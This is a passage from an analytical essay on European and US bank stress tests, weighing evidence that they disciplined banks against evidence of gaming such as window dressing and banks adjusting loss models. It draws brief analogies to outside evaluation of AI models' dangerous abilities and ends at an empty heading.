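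A better argument for the test is that banks raised about €50 billion of capital between January and April 2011, or €46 billion after they repaid some government support. The European Banking Authority had announced the test on 13 January and deliberately gave banks until the end of April to strengthen themselves, according to its *EU-wide stress testing 2011* (2011). The table shows the effect on selected countries, with ratios for the end of the adverse scenario.

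| Country | Ratio without new capital | Ratio with new capital | Banks below 5% without new capital | Banks below 5% with new capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | −0.1% | 9.8% | 3 | 0 |
| Spain | 6.5% | 7.3% | 9 | 5 |
| Italy | 6.5% | 7.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Portugal | 5.2% | 5.7% | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 5.7% | 6.1% | 2 | 2 |
| All tested banks | 7.4% | 7.7% | 20 | 8 |

The new capital is evidence for the discipline defence, but not all of it resulted from the test. The largest improvement was in Ireland, where the central bank had ordered banks to raise €24 billion under the terms of the rescue. If the EBA's €50 billion total includes all of that, Ireland accounts for nearly half. The total also includes government money, conversions of weaker capital into core tier 1 and restructuring plans that authorities had already approved. Banks also knew that stricter international capital rules were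 coming. The EBA says only that banks raised the capital partly with the test in mind, and its figures do not show how much they would have raised without the test.

The total shortfall fell by €24.3 billion, about half of what banks raised. The rest went to banks that would have passed without it, or lifted weak banks' capital beyond the pass mark. This pattern is consistent with banks wanting to look safe in a public test, but also with banks preparing for the new rules.

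The test was less successful at restoring confidence. Andrea Enria, the EBA's chairman, told a committee of the European Parliament that "we did not manage to reassure markets", especially because of how the test had treated government bonds. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* also quotes Syed Kamall, a British member of the parliament, who said that markets had been warning of a 50% loss on Greek bonds while the EBA assumed 15%. Enria also pointed out that Dexia, like many other banks, used an accounting classification for its government bonds that did not require it to hold more capital when their value fell.

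The information the EBA published was more useful than the pass marks. The EBA had asked banks to disclose their government bond holdings in enough detail for investors to test harsher assumptions, so anyone who thought 15% was too low could recalculate a bank's losses at 50%. This supports the evidence defence, although the benefit came from the data and not from the EBA's estimates.

Publishing so much detail was also riskier because Europe had no common backstop for its banks. The EBA wanted banks that fell short to restore their capital from private sources, with government support only if needed. In the countries under most pressure, that support would depend on the same governments whose bonds were causing the losses.

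### Checking the assets first

A stress test starts from the capital in a bank's accounts, and that figure is too high if the bank has not recognized all its bad loans. The Irish test of March 2011 avoided this weakness of the European tests by re-estimating loan losses before projecting the effects of a crisis.

In the earlier worked example, the capital ratio of a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets fell from 12% to 7%. Suppose inspectors find that the bank's loans are worth $3 billion less than its accounts show. If everything else stays the same, including the scenario and the loss model, the ratio starts at 9% and falls to 4%, below the 4.5% minimum.

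In 2014 the European Central Bank applied the same approach across the euro area before it took over supervision of the largest banks. Supervisors and outside auditors examined the assets of 130 banks, checking samples of loan files, the value of collateral and the provisions for bad loans. They adjusted the banks' starting capital before calculating the final stress test results. They cut the value of the banks' assets by €48 billion and classified another €136 billion of loans and other exposures as non-performing, meaning that borrowers had fallen behind or were unlikely to repay in full. The review and the stress test together showed that 25 banks were short of capital by a total of €25 billion, although 12 had already raised enough during the year.

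The review corrected the figures that the test started from, but supervisors could not use it to determine which crisis to prepare for or whether lenders would keep funding a bank. Spain's Banco Popular came through both the 2014 review and the next European test, in 2016, but failed in 2017.

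## The annual US tests and the evidence of discipline

In 2011 the Federal Reserve turned the emergency test of 2009 into an annual review, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR). Each large bank submitted a capital plan listing its proposed dividends and share repurchases, which the Federal Reserve could block. CCAR is a better place to look for a lasting disciplining effect than the 2009 test, because it limited payouts to shareholders in good years, while the 2009 test forced weak banks to raise money during a crisis.

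### Two ways to fail

The numerical half of CCAR worked much like today's test, except that it subtracted all the payouts the bank had planned for the nine quarters. In 2014 a bank had to keep its Tier 1 common capital above 5% of risk-weighted assets throughout and meet several other regulatory minimums. In the other half, examiners judged the bank's planning by looking at whether it understood its own risks, whether its projections were reasonable, and whether its directors and internal controls kept a proper check on the work. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) justifies this second half on the grounds that a standardised test cannot fully capture the risks peculiar to one bank.

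A bank that failed either half of the test needed written permission to make any payout. In practice, the Federal Reserve let such banks continue payouts at the previous year's level but refused any increase. It was more lenient with Bank of America in 2015. It approved the bank's plan, which included $4 billion of share repurchases, but told it to correct "deficiencies" and resubmit (CNNMoney, 2015).

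In 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to five of the 30 capital plans, but only one of the five banks had failed the quantitative test. The table shows some of the results, with each bank's lowest capital ratio in the most severe scenario under its original plan.

| Bank | Lowest ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zions | 4.4% | Objection on the numbers |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | No objection |
| Wells Fargo | 6.1% | No objection |
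| Citigroup | 6.5% | Objection on planning |
| Santander | 7.9% | Objection on planning |
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Objection on planning |

### Citigroup's rejected plan

In 2013, Citigroup had permission to repurchase $1.2 billion of shares and pay a quarterly dividend of one cent, according to the Lincoln Daily News. In 2014, it asked to raise the dividend to five cents and repurchase $6.4 billion of shares, a figure given in IBTimes UK's *Fed Scraps Citi's Share Repurchase and Dividend Plans After Stress Test*. The bank had earned more than $13 billion in 2013, so the request was hardly reckless. Its chief executive, Michael Corbat, told reporters that Citigroup was "one of the best-capitalized financial institutions in the world", the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported. Its capital ratio in the stress scenario was higher than that of JPMorgan Chase or Wells Fargo.

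The Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's capital plan because the bank was weak at projecting revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and because the scenarios it designed for itself did not stress all its activities. The Federal Reserve said that no single weakness would have justified an objection, but that together they cast doubt on the whole plan. Supervisors had already raised some of these problems with the bank, which had not done enough to fix them.

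Citigroup then persuaded a senior executive, Eugene McQuade, to cancel his retirement and lead the next submission. Corbat told staff that McQuade was "fully empowered to do whatever is necessary", in a memo quoted in American Banker's *Citigroup's McQuade Stays Longer to Lead Stress-Test Process*. Corbat also promised to spend more on staff and information systems for capital planning and to pay for it with savings elsewhere, according to a Reuters report quoted by Better Markets. Citigroup and three other banks asked for more time, and the Federal Reserve (2014) extended the deadline from June 2014 to January 2015 but barred any increase in payouts until it had approved a new plan. In March 2015 it raised no objection to Citigroup's plan. Corbat had staked his job on the result, and Reuters' *Citi's Corbat says stress test efforts 'far from over'* reports that he appointed another senior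 executive to lead the following rounds.

Citigroup's response to the Federal Reserve's public objection is fairly good evidence of discipline, because it allows a rough comparison. Supervisors had pointed out some of the same faults before, with little effect, but the bank acted within weeks of the objection, which cost shareholders billions of dollars in payouts. Passing in 2015 showed only that Citigroup could satisfy the Federal Reserve, not that it had become better at foreseeing losses, and no severe recession followed to test this. The equivalent for AI would be an outside body that could hold back a model because its developer had searched carelessly for dangerous abilities, even if the model had scored below the threshold.

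Kohn and Liang (2019), both former senior Federal Reserve officials, looked for the same effect across the industry in *Understanding the Effects of the U.S. Stress Tests*. They interviewed 17 supervisors, bankers, consultants and others who knew the tests well, and all of them thought that CCAR had greatly improved risk management. Before the crisis, banks had mostly studied extreme losses only on their trading desks, and now they studied them for ordinary loans too. Finance chiefs had typically proposed dividends based on last year's profit and the most likely forecast, but under CCAR they first had to discuss a severe recession with the head of risk.

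Agreement among 17 insiders is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of them had built the tests or made a living from them. Kohn and Liang acknowledge that no good measure of the overall improvement exists. The Federal Reserve found fault with the planning of four US banks in 2013, one a year from 2014 to 2017, and none in 2018. Banks may have become better at planning, or better at learning what examiners wanted to see. A few interviewees worried that banks were copying the Federal Reserve's models with effort they could have put into studying their own risks.

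In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced this system with the stress capital buffer, which converts the test result into a capital requirement by formula. It also gave up the power to object on planning grounds and moved its assessment of banks' planning into ordinary, confidential supervision. Banks had complained that this assessment was subjective. Barr now thinks the change may have made the tests less valuable, because it narrowed the range of facts the board could consider about each bank. Even the interviewees who believed that public objections had achieved most of what they could by 2019 expected some banks to backslide without them.

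### The rise in capital

Since the financial crisis, large US banks have raised their common equity from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more. Barr says the stress test contributed directly to this increase. Basel III, a set of international rules that raised minimum capital and added surcharges for the largest banks, also contributed. Banks that had nearly failed in 2008 also had their own reasons to hold more capital. Kohn and Liang treat these causes as impossible to separate.

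Their figures allow a crude estimate of how much the test added to capital requirements. In 2018 the typical fall in a bank's capital ratio under CCAR, including planned payouts, was about 6.25 percentage points. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of about 10.75%. The Basel rules alone required an average globally important bank to hold 8.83%, so the test added perhaps two points. That would be less than a third of the total rise, though two points of capital would still be a substantial benefit.

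Much of the added requirement had little to do with loss models. For the eight largest banks, projected losses after income showed no upward trend between 2014 and 2018, but the amount they wanted to give shareholders grew. Their actual repurchases rose from about 0.5% to 1.4% of risk-weighted assets, and CCAR required a bank to show that it could afford such payouts even in a deep recession. This rule would have imposed discipline even if the loss estimates were poor. Kohn and Liang warned in 2019 that much of the benefit would disappear if the Federal Reserve dropped the rule, and the Federal Reserve dropped most of it a year later when it introduced the stress capital buffer.

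Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023), in *Bank Stress Testing*, looked for signs that regulators were too close to the biggest banks and gave them easy tests. They found that the large trading banks faced the toughest tests, responded with more cautious capital plans and still failed more often than other banks. Political and regulatory connections seemed to make little difference to the numerical results.

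A more basic objection is that regulators can raise capital requirements without a stress test. Turk (2020), in *Stress Testing the Banking Agencies*, argues that the tests rarely give markets, banks or regulators useful new information, and that in substance they resemble decades-old banking rules. If a bank obeys every rule and still fails the test, Turk says, the rules are at fault. On this view the Federal Reserve could simply have set a higher minimum. Barr has moved partway towards that position. He would set the buffers by ordinary regulation, at a level that keeps total capital the same, and use the test to look for weaknesses instead. The argument for basing capital requirements on the test is that they can then respond to new risks and to what each bank owns, which a flat minimum cannot do. That advantage requires the test to be reasonably accurate, so the discipline defence still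 depends partly on accuracy.

### Lending to riskier borrowers

A bank can also reduce its risk by changing whom it lends to. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, set out two opposite predictions, that tested banks would become more careful or that they would chase risky borrowers who pay high interest, to earn back the cost of holding more capital. They compared tested with untested banks before and after the 2009 test, using data from 2004 to 2014 that included individual loans to companies. Once testing began, the tested banks charged companies higher interest relative to benchmark rates and lent smaller amounts for shorter periods. The increase in interest was largest for companies with heavy debts or low profits, which fits the prediction that tested banks would become more careful.

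The weakness of this design is that the tested banks were also the large ones. The biggest banks had lost the most in the crisis and faced many new rules after it, and the comparison does not control for those rules. The comparison would probably have shown some reduction in risky lending even if the Federal Reserve had never run a second test.

Later studies dealt with this by comparing tested banks with each other. One, by Cortés and four colleagues, covers small-business loans between 2012 and 2015. One of the five summarises it in the Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* The researchers measured how close each bank's capital came to the required minimum in the test. They then looked at where each bank lent, and ranked counties by how strongly local employment rises and falls with national employment, since lending is riskier in counties that swing more.

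Banks that came closer to the minimum pulled back more from risky counties. When a bank's result was worse by 1.4 percentage points, a typical difference between banks, its new small-business lending fell by 2.5% more in the riskiest quarter of counties than in the safest. Almost all of this decline was in counties where the bank had no branch. Where it had branches and knew its customers, it kept lending but raised interest rates by 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.14 elsewhere. Rates on the safest loans did not reliably change.

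This is better evidence than a comparison of large with small banks, because all the banks studied faced the tests and most of the same new rules. But banks with poor results may have differed in some other way, such as having more bad loans left over from the crisis. Brattle's *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns* describes a study that compares banks just above the size at which testing starts with banks just below it. That study also found that testing reduced risk-taking, but that banks crowded into the same safer assets. However, other post-crisis rules used some of the same size limits, so they may explain part of the difference.

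Other lenders made most of the loans that tested banks gave up. Cortés and colleagues found that total small-business credit did not fall in the affected counties, because small local banks outside the tests took a larger share. Kohn and Liang describe a similar result for big companies from Berrospide and Edge, two Federal Reserve economists. Berrospide and Edge studied firms that borrowed from several tested banks at once, so they could hold a firm's demand for credit constant. Banks with larger projected falls in capital lent less to the same firm, but the firm's total debt did not fall, and generally neither did its investment. But Bräuning and Fillat found that companies borrowing from banks with worse results reduced their investment growth (*How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

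The tests probably made large banks safer, but some of the risk moved to lenders that the Federal Reserve did not test. That may be a good trade, because a small bank can usually fail without endangering the rest of the system, and it may know local borrowers better. Still, risk to society as a whole fell by less than the tested banks' accounts suggest.

Bank lobby groups cite the same facts as evidence of harm. The Bank Policy Institute's *Stress Tests and Capital Surcharges Are Curtailing Lending to Small Businesses* cites the Cortés study along with work by Chen, Hanson and Stein, who found slower wage growth in counties where the four largest banks had cut small-business lending. The wage finding is serious, but those banks began cutting in 2008, before any supervisory stress test, and the three economists say they cannot tell which of several causes kept the banks from returning. The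 Cortés study supports the claim that stress tests reduced large banks' lending to small businesses, but contradicts any claim that they reduced small-business credit as a whole.

### Disagreement between models

Large banks had to run the Federal Reserve's scenario through their own models too. This makes it possible to see how much a result depends on the modeller, since the bank, the date and the imagined recession are all the same. Bassett and Berrospide (2018), in *The Impact of Post-Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending*, measured the difference:

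**Capital gap = lowest ratio in the bank's models − lowest ratio in the Federal Reserve's models**

Morgan Stanley began the 2015 test with a capital ratio of 15.2%. The ratio fell to 8.6% in the bank's own models and to 6.3% in the Federal Reserve's, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Under today's buffer formula, that gap would amount to $2.3 billion of capital for a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

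Most gaps were smaller, with an average of about 0.7 points between 2015 and 2017. The positive average is consistent with banks' obvious motive to produce optimistic projections, but in more than a quarter of cases the gap was negative, meaning that the bank projected a worse result for itself than the Federal Reserve did. Honest modellers evidently disagree by amounts that matter, partly because they project different income. When the buffer of Citizens Financial Group rose from 4% to 4.5%, the bank said that the Federal Reserve had projected a far larger fall in revenue than the bank had, as American Banker's *After passing stress tests, big banks plan to increase dividends* reports. These comparisons don't show whose projections were right, because the hypothetical recession never happened.

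After 2012, banks with large gaps kept building capital, while the capital ratios of banks with small gaps levelled off at around 12%. Bassett and Berrospide read this as a sign that the supervisory test contributed to the increase, though large-gap banks may also have been the ones facing higher surcharges. They found no sign that a larger gap slowed a bank's lending, which is evidence against the claim by The Clearing House, a bank lobby group, that the tests force banks to ration credit. Both economists worked for the Federal Reserve, so they were not neutral either. Their method measures only the effect of the extra severity of the Federal Reserve's models, so their result is compatible with the finding that the tests as a whole shifted loans away from risky borrowers.

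Results also changed from year to year. Kohn and Liang compared banks' projected losses, net of income, in successive tests. The correlation ranged from 0.75 between 2015 and 2016 to 0.93 between 2017 and 2018, where 1 would mean that one year's results perfectly predicted the next year's. For the eight largest banks, the average projected loss varied between about 3.3% and 5.5% of risk-weighted assets during five years of steady economic growth. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2016* (2016) lists changes in banks' capital and portfolios among the causes, alongside new scenarios and revised models, so the variation is only partly due to model dependence.

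Banks have complained that such unpredictability makes them hold extra capital as a precaution. Kohn and Liang found no relation between how much a bank's results varied and how much capital it held above the minimum. Some unpredictability is also useful, because a bank that can predict its result very closely can start to adjust its business to suit the test. According to a study they cite, the correlation for loan losses alone reached 0.99 in the early years of CCAR.

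### Improving the result without reducing the risk

*An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compared tested and untested banks quarter by quarter. Tested banks' capital ratios rose more than those of untested banks in the quarter whose balance sheet the Federal Reserve used as its starting point, but the difference reversed afterwards. The natural explanation is window dressing, in which a bank makes itself look stronger for the test. The study also found that tested banks reduced their dividends more than untested banks did, which is closer to discipline because the money stays in the bank. Both findings can be true, because a bank can hold more capital than it used to and still raise its ratio temporarily for the test.

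Barr describes a more elaborate method. In the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which has a buffer of 5.5%, buys a hedge that pays $1 billion in the scenario. Its lowest ratio rises from 7% to 8% and its buffer falls to 4.5%, so it can pay an extra $1 billion to its shareholders. But the hedge is short-term. If a real recession develops slowly, the contract expires, a new one costs far more, and the bank faces its losses with $1 billion less capital. Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, which he presents as one example among several.

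A bank can aim close to the minimum without gaming the test. CCAR gave banks one chance to reduce their planned payouts after seeing the Federal Reserve's preliminary figures. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs used it in 2014 to get back above the minimums. Three large banks did the same in 2015, and American Banker's *Citigroup Outflanks Peers in Fed's Stress Test* notes that some observers thought banks had become more comfortable pushing the limits. These banks were asking for as much as they could get, but their smaller payouts left them with real capital, which a macro hedge does not do if it expires before the recession.

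### Whether 2020 tested the tests

Kohn and Liang warned in 2019 that the US economy had been growing ever since the annual tests began, so nobody knew how tested banks would behave in a downturn. In their example of a moderate recession, an average bank among the eight largest sees its capital ratio fall from 12.3% to 8.8% over the year. The bank could easily survive that, but it might cut lending during the recession to avoid failing the next year's test. Preventing such cuts is one of the main purposes of the tests.

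The pandemic arrived a few months later, and US unemployment rose to nearly 15% in April 2020, well above the 10% peak in the Federal Reserve's usual scenario. In June the Federal Reserve published an extra analysis of what the pandemic might do to 34 large banks. According to 24/7 Wall St. (2020), the analysis projected loan losses of $560–700 billion and a fall in the banks' combined capital ratio from 12.0% to between 7.7% and 9.9%. The Federal Reserve then suspended share repurchases for the third quarter, capped dividends and told the banks to submit new capital plans. In this first real emergency since 2009, it applied these limits to strong and weak banks alike instead of relying only on the capital buffers that its test had just produced.

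The projected losses did not come. By the end of the year the large banks' combined capital ratio had risen to about 13%. Congress had approved some $2 trillion of relief in March, including payments to households, higher unemployment benefits and forgivable loans to small businesses, which helped many people who lost their jobs keep paying their debts. The Federal Reserve had bought huge amounts of bonds to calm markets, and the limits on payouts had kept capital inside the banks. Because the banks had so much support, their survival is weak evidence of whether the models had estimated recession losses correctly. The episode also didn't show how banks lend when their capital is falling.

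One part of the 2020 test, a sudden market shock, happened to resemble the real shock of March 2020. In *The Fed's stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change*, two advocates for the banking industry call this an inadvertent backtest and argue that the models failed it. Their employers would gain from lower projected losses, but checking the models against that event is a sound idea. The comparison is loose, though, because markets recovered within months, after the Federal Reserve intervened, and the test is meant to show what banks would lose without such a rescue.

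The clearest benefit in 2020 was the capital that banks already had when the pandemic began. In the Federal Reserve's worst projection, banks' combined capital ratio fell by 4.3 percentage points to 7.7%. If they had started at 5%, as in the financial crisis, the same fall would have left them with 0.7%.

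## The 2016 European test, where discipline and gaming were both measured

In 2016 European banks again projected their own losses in a stress test, and economists later studied the test for evidence of both discipline and gaming. Four of them compared how much risk banks took before and after the test. Two others checked whether banks had changed their loss models to suit the new scenario. We can use their results to examine how large each effect was in a single test.

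In the adverse scenario, the EU economy shrank by 1.2% in 2016 and 1.3% in 2017, then grew by 0.7% in 2018. The EBA's *2016 EU-wide stress test results* (2016) put the combined CET1 ratio of 51 banks at 13.2% before the scenario and 9.4% after it. The largest losses, €349 billion, were on loans. Norway's DNB lost almost no capital, while the ratio at Italy's Monte dei Paschi fell from 12.0% to −2.2%.

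Like today's EU tests, the 2016 test had no pass mark. Supervisors used the results to help set each bank's capital guidance, the amount they expect it to hold above its binding requirements. For euro-area banks they did this "in a non-mechanistic way", according to *Stress test shows improved resilience of euro area banking system* (2016), from the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB put another 56 of the euro-area banks it supervises through the same test but generally did not publish their individual results.

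### Three rounds of questions

Each bank ran the scenario through its own models and entered the projections in 35 standard templates. Banks had reasons to make optimistic projections, since a good result could lower their capital guidance and impress investors. The ECB therefore reviewed the figures in three rounds between April and July. Its staff checked them against the EBA's rules, the ECB's own models and the projections of similar banks. If a figure was too far from these benchmarks, they sent the bank a notice called a flag.

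Suppose a bank projects that it will lose 2% of its company loans, while the ECB's model projects 3%. After the first round, the bank has to raise its estimate or send evidence to justify it. If the bank still hasn't convinced the ECB in the last round, it has to accept the ECB's view. The published result therefore combines the bank's projections with the ECB's corrections. An AI equivalent would be an outside evaluator who independently estimates a model's abilities and makes the developer explain any lower score.

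### Risk at tested and untested banks

Using the ECB's confidential records, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, examined whether this process made banks safer. Two of the four economists worked at the ECB. They measured credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay, by a bank's risk-weight density:

**Risk-weight density = risk-weighted credit exposures ÷ total credit exposures**

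Credit exposures are mainly loans and bonds. A bank that replaces risky company loans with safe mortgages lowers its density. The density of tested banks averaged 43.7% before the test, according to the economists' summary on VoxEU, a website for economic research.

The economists compared 63 tested banks with 69 untested ones in 2015, before the test, and in 2017, after it. Density fell in both groups, but by 2.7 percentage points more at the tested banks. The gap grew to 4.2 points when the economists adjusted for differences in size, capital, profits, business model and national conditions. For a bank with €100 billion of exposures and average density, a 4.2-point fall would cut risk-weighted assets from €43.7 billion to €39.5 billion, or by about a tenth.

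The tested banks were much larger, with average assets of €287 billion, compared with €8.8 billion for the untested banks. To make the groups more similar, the economists dropped the largest tested banks and the smallest untested ones in stages. The estimated fall in risk ranged from 3.0 to 5.5 points, but was no longer statistically significant when only the 15 smallest tested banks remained. The economists also found a fall in risk when they matched tested banks with similar untested ones.

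These checks account for size but not for who supervised the banks. The ECB supervised the tested banks directly, a job it had taken on only in late 2014, while national authorities supervised nearly all the untested ones. If the ECB was generally stricter, the measured effect of the test would include the effects of that strictness. But the measured effect could also be too small, because the EBA announced the test in July 2015 and some banks may have begun to reduce risk during the "before" period.

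Density can also fall because a bank reports lower risk weights for the same loans. Many large banks calculate these weights with their own models. The economists therefore repeated the comparison using only exposures for which regulators fix the weights, and the result hardly changed. Tested banks also became less likely to default relative to untested ones, according to both a Moody's estimate and a measure calculated from the banks' accounts.

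But the study found no relative change in tested banks' share of bad loans or in their leverage, which compares capital with total assets without weighting them by risk. The fall in density also seems to have come mainly from adding fairly safe exposures, though the economists could not establish this statistically. Adding such exposures lowers a bank's risk per euro lent but doesn't remove its old risky loans.

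### The effect of closer scrutiny

The better evidence for discipline comes from differences among the tested banks, since the ECB supervised all of them. Kok and colleagues measured scrutiny by how many credit-risk flags a bank received, how much capital they could have cost it, and how many rounds they lasted. The table shows, in percentage points, how much further density fell at banks under closer scrutiny.

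| Measure of scrutiny | Estimate including untested banks | Estimate among tested banks only |
|---|---|---|
| More flags than the median bank | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Flags with a larger possible effect on capital | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Flags over a longer period | 2.5 | No clear effect |

The second row of the first column shows no effect because of one unusual bank. When the economists limited the influence of extreme values, banks whose flags could have cost more capital also reduced risk more. The number of flags gave the most consistent results. If about half the tested banks were above the median, the average effect of 4.2 points implies a fall of about 7 points at the heavily questioned banks and between 1 and 2 points at the others, which would mean that taking the test had little effect by itself.

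Kok and colleagues found no relation between a bank's density before the test and the scrutiny it received. This counts against the explanation that supervisors sent more flags to riskier banks, which also had more risk to shed. Size, recent loan growth and reliance on internal models did not explain the result either. But the ECB did not send flags at random. A bank with many flags may have had weak risk managers whom its directors already planned to replace, and the study could not observe such plans.

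The economists also tested whether capital guidance or publicity disciplined banks. Banks with higher guidance did not reduce their density more than other tested banks, and the 31 banks with published results did not reduce it more than the 32 whose results mostly stayed confidential. The version in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation*, by Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023), reports the same two findings. It adds that scrutiny works only where a bank already has a strong risk management culture, which would mean the test did least for the banks that most needed discipline.

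These findings do not rule out that capital requirements or publicity discipline banks in other settings. European capital guidance is not legally binding, whereas the US stress capital buffer limits what a bank can pay out. Publicity may affect parts of a bank's business that risk-weight density does not capture. *The certification role of the EU-wide stress testing exercises*, a study of tests from 2014 to 2021, found that shares in banks with poor results tended to fall and become more volatile. Investors evidently paid attention to the results, even if the banks did not make safer loans because of them.

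### Loss models that changed with the scenario

Evidence of gaming comes from two Federal Reserve economists, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. The EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan and year. From these figures, the economists worked backwards to an estimate of the bank's loss model, in this form:

**Log-odds of the loss rate = bank's constant + bank's sensitivity × country's economic conditions**

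The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the loss rate to one minus the loss rate, and using them keeps every projected rate between 0% and 100%. The measure of economic conditions combines growth, inflation and unemployment. The economists estimated one set of models from the 2014 test and another from the 2016 test, so they could run the 2014 models on the 2016 scenario. This separates the causes of a change in projected losses, as illustrated by a hypothetical bank whose loans stay the same.

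| Loss model | Scenario | Projected loss (€bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2014 | 2.0 |
| 2014 | 2016 | 2.6 |
| 2016 | 2016 | 2.1 |

The new scenario adds €0.6 billion to this bank's losses and the new model removes €0.5 billion. The bank's published loss rises by only €0.1 billion, which doesn't show either change.

Across 50 banks, Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the more the 2016 scenario would have increased a bank's losses under its old model, the more its new model reduced them. Each year's models also seemed to suit that year's scenario. The 2016 models gave lower total losses than the 2014 models on the 2016 scenario and loans, but higher losses on the 2014 scenario and loans. If the models had changed only because banks' loans had become safer, the 2016 models should have given lower losses in both cases.

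*How EU banks modelled their stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs 2018), a shorter account, estimates that total loan losses would have been about 28% higher if banks had kept their 2014 models. The difference equalled 1.7% of CET1 capital for the average bank and an average of 15% for the ten banks that benefited most. At a bank with the average starting CET1 ratio of 13.2%, a 15% difference is about two percentage points, more than half the average fall in the ratio during the test.

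Part of this pattern could be an artefact of the method. The €2.6 billion in the example is an estimate of a projection that the bank never made, and it is used to calculate both the scenario effect and the model effect. If the correct figure were €2.3 billion, the new scenario would add only €0.3 billion and the new model would remove only €0.2 billion. Random errors in such estimates would make the two effects appear to offset each other even if no bank had gamed the test.

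Investors' reaction is harder to explain away. In the two days after the results came out, share prices and the cost of insuring bank debt against default both rose more at banks whose new models had reduced projected losses more. If investors had thought these banks' loans were safer, the insurance cost should have fallen. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected supervisors to require less capital from these banks, leaving more money for shareholders and less protection for lenders.

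ECB economists later found the same pattern, although it reflected badly on the ECB's own test. In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks’ risk-taking*, Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019) repeated the analysis for 85 banks using confidential data. The pattern appeared in both the banks' original submissions and the final results, so three rounds of questions had not removed it. It was stronger among banks whose results the EBA published. The economists think this is because those banks relied more on internal models, but publicity may also have given them more reason to want a good result.

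This second analysis has better data but uses the same method, so the doubt about estimation errors remains. Covas, in a criticism published by the Bank Policy Institute, pointed out that the method ignores each bank's starting default rate, even though later losses depend on it. The ECB economists accept that this criticism is valid in principle. They therefore describe their results as indications of gaming. These results and the investors' reaction make it likely that some banks gamed the test, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

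### Projected losses checked against real ones

In *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (2017), Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara reached a more favourable view of an earlier test, from 2014. They developed the method of recovering banks' models that Niepmann and Stebunovs later adapted. They entered the growth, inflation and unemployment that actually followed the test into the recovered models, and compared the predicted losses with banks' provisions for bad loans.

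On average, the predictions were neither too high nor too low, for both large and small banks. They explained 43% of the differences between actual losses and the test's baseline forecasts in 2014, and 21% in 2015. This is good evidence that European projections contained information about banks' risks, which the evidence defence depends on.

But the economy grew slightly faster than the baseline forecast in those years, so the backtest is weak evidence about losses in a severe recession. It also left out 32 banks with restructuring plans, which had received government support after the financial crisis. Among the banks it covered, losses were higher than the models predicted in Italy, to a lesser extent in Spain, and more generally in countries whose banks were weak to begin with.

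The favourable backtest is compatible with gaming in 2016 because it checked the models banks used before the changes. Niepmann and Stebunovs also found that the models' overall ability to predict losses stayed about the same in 2016. Models tended to improve at banks with thin capital and get worse at stronger banks, perhaps because supervisors examined weak banks more closely. The test could therefore give a reasonable estimate of total losses while making some individual banks look too safe.

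Philippon and colleagues found that the 2011 test predicted losses much less well than the 2014 test. They connect the improvement to the ECB's central checks and to the shared but incomplete backstops that Europe created between the two tests. That fits Judge's argument about backstops. But comparing two tests cannot separate these causes, and the less detailed data published for 2011 would have made the predictions worse anyway.

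### Banco Popular

In the adverse scenario of the 2016 test, the CET1 ratio of Banco Popular, a Spanish commercial bank, fell from 13.1% to 7.0%, the third-lowest result among the 51 banks. The EU was still phasing in a stricter definition of capital, under which the ratio fell from 10.2% to 6.6%. Anyone who compared the banks could see that Popular was one of the weaker ones, but its ratio stayed above the 4.5% minimum.

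Ten months later Banco Popular failed. Its share price had fallen by more than half in a week because investors doubted that it could sell assets, raise capital or find a buyer (Neumann, 2017, *Santander Buys Banco Popular After ECB Determined Rival Was 'Likely to Fail'*). On 6 June 2017 the ECB decided that Popular was failing or likely to fail, because its access to cash had worsened so much in the preceding days that it would soon be unable to pay its debts (ECB, 2017).

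The next day the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, transferred all of Popular's shares and capital instruments to Santander, a larger Spanish bank. The SRB (2017) said the sale protected all depositors. Santander paid €1, according to ECO News' *Santander acquires Banco Popular for one euro* (2017).

The test could not have detected a loss of funding like this one, because it held balance sheets fixed and so assumed that depositors and lenders would stay. The test that Dexia passed in 2011 also held balance sheets fixed.

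Popular was short of capital as well as cash. Central Banking's *ECB approves resolution of Spanish bank* reports that Santander was set to raise €7 billion to cover a capital shortfall at Popular. A buyer deciding overnight will probably estimate cautiously, but a shortfall that large suggests the bank's assets were worth much less than its accounts showed. The finding that models had underestimated losses at Spanish banks supports this, though it does not concern Popular specifically.

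A month after the 2016 results, De Groen (2016) argued in *The EBA EU-wide Stress Test 2016* that they mainly reflected risks that had already materialised. Bad loans that banks had already identified, along with lending to companies and governments, explained much of the difference between their results. The results therefore still depended on how fully each bank had recognised its bad loans, even though the 2014 asset review was meant to correct incomplete recognition.

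Kok and colleagues left out banks in resolution, a rule that would exclude a failed bank like Popular. Their evidence for discipline therefore comes from banks that survived, and cannot show whether supervisors' questions make failures less common.

### Whether a gamed test can still reduce risk

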